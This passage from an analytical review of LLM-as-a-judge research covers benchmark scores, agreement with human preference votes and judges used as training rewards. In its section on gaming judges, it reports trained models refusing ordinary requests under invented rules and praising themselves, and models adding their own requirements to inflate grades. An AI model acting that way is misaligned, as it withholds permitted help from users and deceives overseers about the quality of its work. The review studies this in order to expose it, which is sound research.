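| General instructions | 29.7 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| Hallucination | 30.4 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | 49.9 | 53.9 | 71.3 |
| General | 59.0 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 50.6 | 55.6 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning | 51.7 | 53.1 | 64.9 |
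| Safety | 31.7 | 32.9 | 66.8 |
| Questions about images | 56.5 | 68.9 | 87.2 |

The final judge beats GPT-4o by 1.2 points in one of the eight categories, but trails it by 8.6 points on the first benchmark as a whole and by 17.4 on the second. A claim that it beats GPT-4o would be true of that category but misleading as a summary. It is fairer to say that an 11-billion-parameter model improved a lot on one benchmark and a little on the other, and came close to a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on the first.

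Neither benchmark was fully held out, because the researchers stopped training when the scores on them leveled off. Choosing among only four rounds can't have raised the overall scores much. It would matter more for individual categories, whose scores move up and down between rounds. The hallucination score, for example, went from 52.9 to 42.6 to 51.4 over the last three rounds.

The researchers also trained a judge on pairs built from known correct answers. The judge trained on majority answers did better, by 8.6% on reasoning in VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on questions about images, partly because more of its pairs passed the filter. The text judges EvalPlanner and J1 relied on known answers for their MATH pairs, and this result suggests that a developer might be able to do without them.

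Safety barely improved, from 31.7 to 32.9, which the researchers attribute to training data that contained no harmful or biased content. But in the Self-Taught Evaluator's experiments, safety scores rose by at least 10 points whatever the training pairs were about, even with mathematics and coding pairs that weren't chosen for harmful content. The text judges' seed model may have had better safety standards to draw on, in which case a developer starting from a weaker model shouldn't count on the same safety gain without training pairs chosen for harmful content.

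## Checking agreement with people and usefulness as a training reward

J1's gains on held-out benchmarks come mostly from spotting wrong answers better. Developers also use judges to predict which of two acceptable answers people will prefer, and label-free training has changed this ability much less. The human labels for testing this ability come from MT-Bench, the HelpSteer2 validation set and the half of PPE that consists of people's votes.

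### Why "on par with GPT-4" means little on MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and experts cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues left out ties, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (seed) | 77.8% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, round 1 | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 78.7% |
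| Round 3 | 78.9% |
| Round 4 | 77.5% |
| Round 5 | 78.9% |
| Round 5, with 32 votes | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 79.1% |

Wang and colleagues accurately describe their judge as on par with GPT-4 or slightly better, but that description fits the seed model nearly as well. Five rounds of training raised the RewardBench score by more than 12 points but agreement with people by only 1.1 points, and the fourth-round judge agreed with people slightly less than the seed model did.

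The scores in the table span only two points, which is too narrow a range to rank the judges. Even if all 3,000 votes were independent and none were ties, the 95% margin on each score would be about ±1.5 points. The real margin is wider because the votes cluster on 80 questions. The test barely separates GPT-4 from a seed model that is far behind it on RewardBench, so it can't show that a new judge is as good as GPT-4.

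Disagreement among people also compresses the scores. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. (They count contradictory verdicts in the two orders as a tie, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with the 79.1% above.)

If two people agree 80% of the time and vote independently, the highest score a judge could get is between 80% and about 89%, depending on how their disagreements are spread across the pairs of answers. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer in 60% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 40%. Two people would then agree 80% of the time, and a perfect judge would also match a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, because it could match only half the votes on the evenly split pairs. Now suppose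 that in every pair about 89% of people prefer the same answer. Two people would still agree about 80% of the time, but a judge that always picked the popular answer would match 89% of votes. The Self-Taught Evaluator could therefore be almost at the limit or ten points below it, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Larger gains on HelpSteer2, almost none on PPE votes

The Self-Taught Evaluator made clearer progress on the HelpSteer2 validation set. Its accuracy, averaged over both response orders, rose from 65.5% to 71.0% after five rounds, with a high of 71.4% after the fourth. Position-consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. These figures imply that the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders fell from 25.5% to 18.6%, so the gain can't come only from steadier verdicts.

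HelpSteer2's labels combine ratings from several annotators, so they should be less noisy than single votes. The formula Wang and colleagues used to turn the ratings into training labels gives correctness the largest weight (0.80), followed by helpfulness (0.65), complexity (0.55) and coherence (0.45), and gives verbosity a negative weight (-0.40). If they labeled the validation pairs the same way, which seems likely, a judge could gain several points just by getting better at noticing mistakes.

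PPE's votes come from ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site, each voting on answers to their own question. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges on about 10,200 of these pairs, showing each pair in one random order. J1-Llama-70B scored 66.3%, compared with 65.9% for its seed model. The standard error with that many pairs is about half a point, so the 0.4-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. EvalPlanner, trained on the same synthetic pairs, scored 65.6%, slightly below the seed. Both judges scored below the 67.1% listed for GPT-4o, and J1 reached only 67.0% even when 32 of its judgments were combined. On PPE's Correctness half, J1 gained 7.2 points over the seed.

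The 8-billion-parameter J1 did improve its agreement with the votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%, but it started from a much lower score. The small EvalPlanner fell to 55.5%.

### Taste or noise?

One explanation for the flat result is that synthetic pairs teach the judge to spot errors but not to predict people's tastes. In a typical training pair, the bad answer responds to a different question or reaches a wrong result. People on a chatbot site often choose between two correct answers, and the judge's training data doesn't show whether they prefer a warmer tone or a shorter reply.

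Alternatively, the votes may be so noisy that every good judge gets stuck at about the same score. Frick and colleagues already had some evidence for this in 2024, when the best entry in their results, an ensemble of several judges, reached only 68.6%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested much stronger models:

| Judge | Accuracy on PPE's human votes |
|---|---|
| J1's seed model | 65.9% |
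| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% to 67.7%, depending on the prompt |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 64.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% |

(The prompts differ between studies, so small gaps mean little.)

A year of rapid progress after GPT-4o raised agreement with these votes by about two points at best. Gemini 3 Pro scores seven points below its predecessor on them, although it scores slightly higher on RewardBench 2. If the votes mostly measured a skill that J1 lacks, these newer models should have scored much higher.

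Human labels don't seem to help much either. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges on a mixture that included human preferences from HelpSteer3, and rewarded them for correct verdicts. Accuracy on the PPE votes rose by 1.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. This makes J1's 0.4-point gain without human votes look less disappointing.

Noise is therefore probably the main reason J1's score stayed flat, but it can't be the only one, because some judges score three points higher. Nobody can calculate the ceiling from PPE, because each pair has only one vote. Someone would have to collect several votes per pair and rescore the judges on the pairs where people clearly agree. A judge that learned only to detect errors would still show no gain on pairs where both answers are correct but people clearly prefer one.

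### Picking the best answer is easier to predict than training

A judge that agrees with people or spots errors may still be a poor guide for improving another model. Developers use judges for this in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the judge picks one, and in reinforcement learning, where the judge's scores serve as the reward.

Selecting among answers is the more predictable use. Malik and colleagues had one 8-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of the answers it selected, and the large number of reward models makes this estimate fairly precise.

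They also used 17 reward models to train the same model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but above that level, a higher RewardBench 2 score did not mean a better trained model. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models about as good as one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which averaged 60.3.

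Some top-scoring reward models did badly when used for training. Results dropped sharply if the reward model started from a different branch of a model family than the model it was training, or had learned from a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished model. If this also holds for judges that write out their reasoning, a developer training a Qwen model would do better to rerun J1's recipe on Qwen than to use J1 itself.

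Frick and colleagues had people assess the trained models, which few studies have done. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes in September 2024.

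The best trained model got an Arena score of 1216 and the worst got 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement over the original Llama, which scored 1178, including the Skywork model that topped the RewardBench leaderboard that fall.

Overall, PPE's metrics reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results, and accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. RewardBench scores correlated negatively. With nine models, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics before finding the best. They also chose the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the negative correlation shows only that RewardBench couldn't rank high-scoring models, and doesn't imply that a model scoring 90 is worse than one scoring 60.

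J1 failed to improve the kind of accuracy that best predicted the Arena results, which is a weakness. Average accuracy on Correctness, which J1 did improve, also correlated well with those results, though less strongly.

This experiment is closer to selection than it looks. Each reward model scored a fixed batch of answers once, before training began, so Llama could not learn what the reward model overrates by generating new answers and having them scored.

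### What researchers have found since 2024

In December 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in its Qwen2.5 technical report that higher scores on reward model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to better models after reinforcement learning. Later experiments mostly support this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the problem a "proxy gap" and reports that its own scores predict the results of selection and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

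Lai and colleagues compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, then used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies' rewards rose steadily, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The likely cause is that RRM-32B more often gives the right verdict for a bad reason. In the paper's example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but a model trained with the judge's scores as its reward would learn to write bullet points.

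To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasoning matched it. On their pairwise version of RewardBench 2, the reasoning behind 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts did not match the reference, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

They also trained their own judges, rewarding some for every correct verdict, as in J1, and others only when the verdict was correct and the reasoning also passed the check. They then used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, which had averaged 53.9 over eight tests before this training.

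| Judge used for training | Correct verdicts | Correct with sound reasons | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
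| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

(The two middle columns are for the RewardBench 2 pairs.)

The second row should worry anyone who plans to use a J1-style judge as a reward. Training the judge on verdicts made it 6.5 points more accurate, but the model trained with it did half a point worse than the one trained with the untrained judge. J1's reward also ignores the reasons for a verdict, though this result doesn't test J1 itself, which had different training data and a much larger seed.

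Across the judges, plain accuracy correlated with the trained models' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy with sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. There seem to have been only seven judges, so neither range is precise. The trained models improved most on tests like Arena-Hard, where another LLM judge grades the answers. In the best run, the Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while scores on competition mathematics fell slightly.

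### How trained models game their judges

Models can easily score higher on Arena-Hard than their answers deserve. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the most detailed experiment. Researchers at Meta and Yale trained Qwen3 judges to predict the score, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b would give an answer. They then used these judges to train three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b grade the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

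| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

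(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.)

In all four cases, the scores from the judge used for training kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought that all four had succeeded. Agreement didn't predict the outcome either, since the judge with the highest agreement failed. The third judge is the most similar to J1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

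The fourth judge had not solved the problem, although it appeared to. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the models trained against a reasoning judge. The model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and then praise its own response. gpt-oss-120b rated these refusals favorably even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such answers.

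They also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative writing questions. Another Llama, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2 on the section for hard prompts, where GPT-4.1 itself scores 60.6. This second Llama had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

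A separate evaluator is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Here gpt-oss-120b had also supplied the training labels and the example reasoning, so the judges probably learned to miss the same flaws it did, which nobody would have noticed without reading the answers.

Pairwise judges like J1 are also slower to train with. Ranking eight answers to a prompt takes 28 comparisons but only eight separate scores, and in this study training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

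*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used models from different companies for the training reward and the evaluation. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions using the same kind of list.

On medical questions, Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72% by step 600. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Stricter grading by Claude would explain lower scores throughout, but not scores that fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. A judge from the GPT-4 family can therefore be a poor training reward after a few hundred steps, so matching GPT-4's accuracy is a low bar for a judge used this way.

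Yang and colleagues improved results somewhat by leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But even with half of the criteria left out, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak.

None of these experiments used the three Meta judges as rewards, and the J1 and EvalPlanner papers mainly report benchmark scores. The judges' value for training other models is unknown.

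### A statistical test for replacing annotators

A developer who only wants a judge to replace human annotators can test directly whether it can. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that needs at least three human labels per item, and finds that about 100 items are often enough. Unlike earlier tests, it doesn't require the same people to label every item, or even a record of who gave which label, so it works with most crowdsourced data.

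The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repetition, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Make a second copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The judge passes if the following value is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions:

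mixed agreement − human agreement + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The last term is how much agreement a developer is willing to lose. If human agreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above roughly 0.34. A judge can also raise agreement if its labels are closer to the shared view than a typical person's.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 95. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, agreement among people was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24.

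The test seems to pass the right judges. On an image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 setups at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test doesn't work when people hardly agree, because even random answers can pass if human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall below that.

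PPE's votes can't be used for this test because each pair has only one. A developer who wanted to replace annotators with J1 would need three people to vote on each of about 100 pairs from the intended task. Collecting those 300 votes would cost little compared with training a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the result would be better evidence of whether J1 can replace the annotators than another point on RewardBench. If J1 passed, the result would apply only to answers like those in the sample, not to the unusual ones a model may produce when it is trained with J1's judgments as the reward.

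An average over all annotators can also hide poor agreement with some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled everyone's labels. When they ran the test for each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed for all 13, and the other three failed with Latinx annotators.
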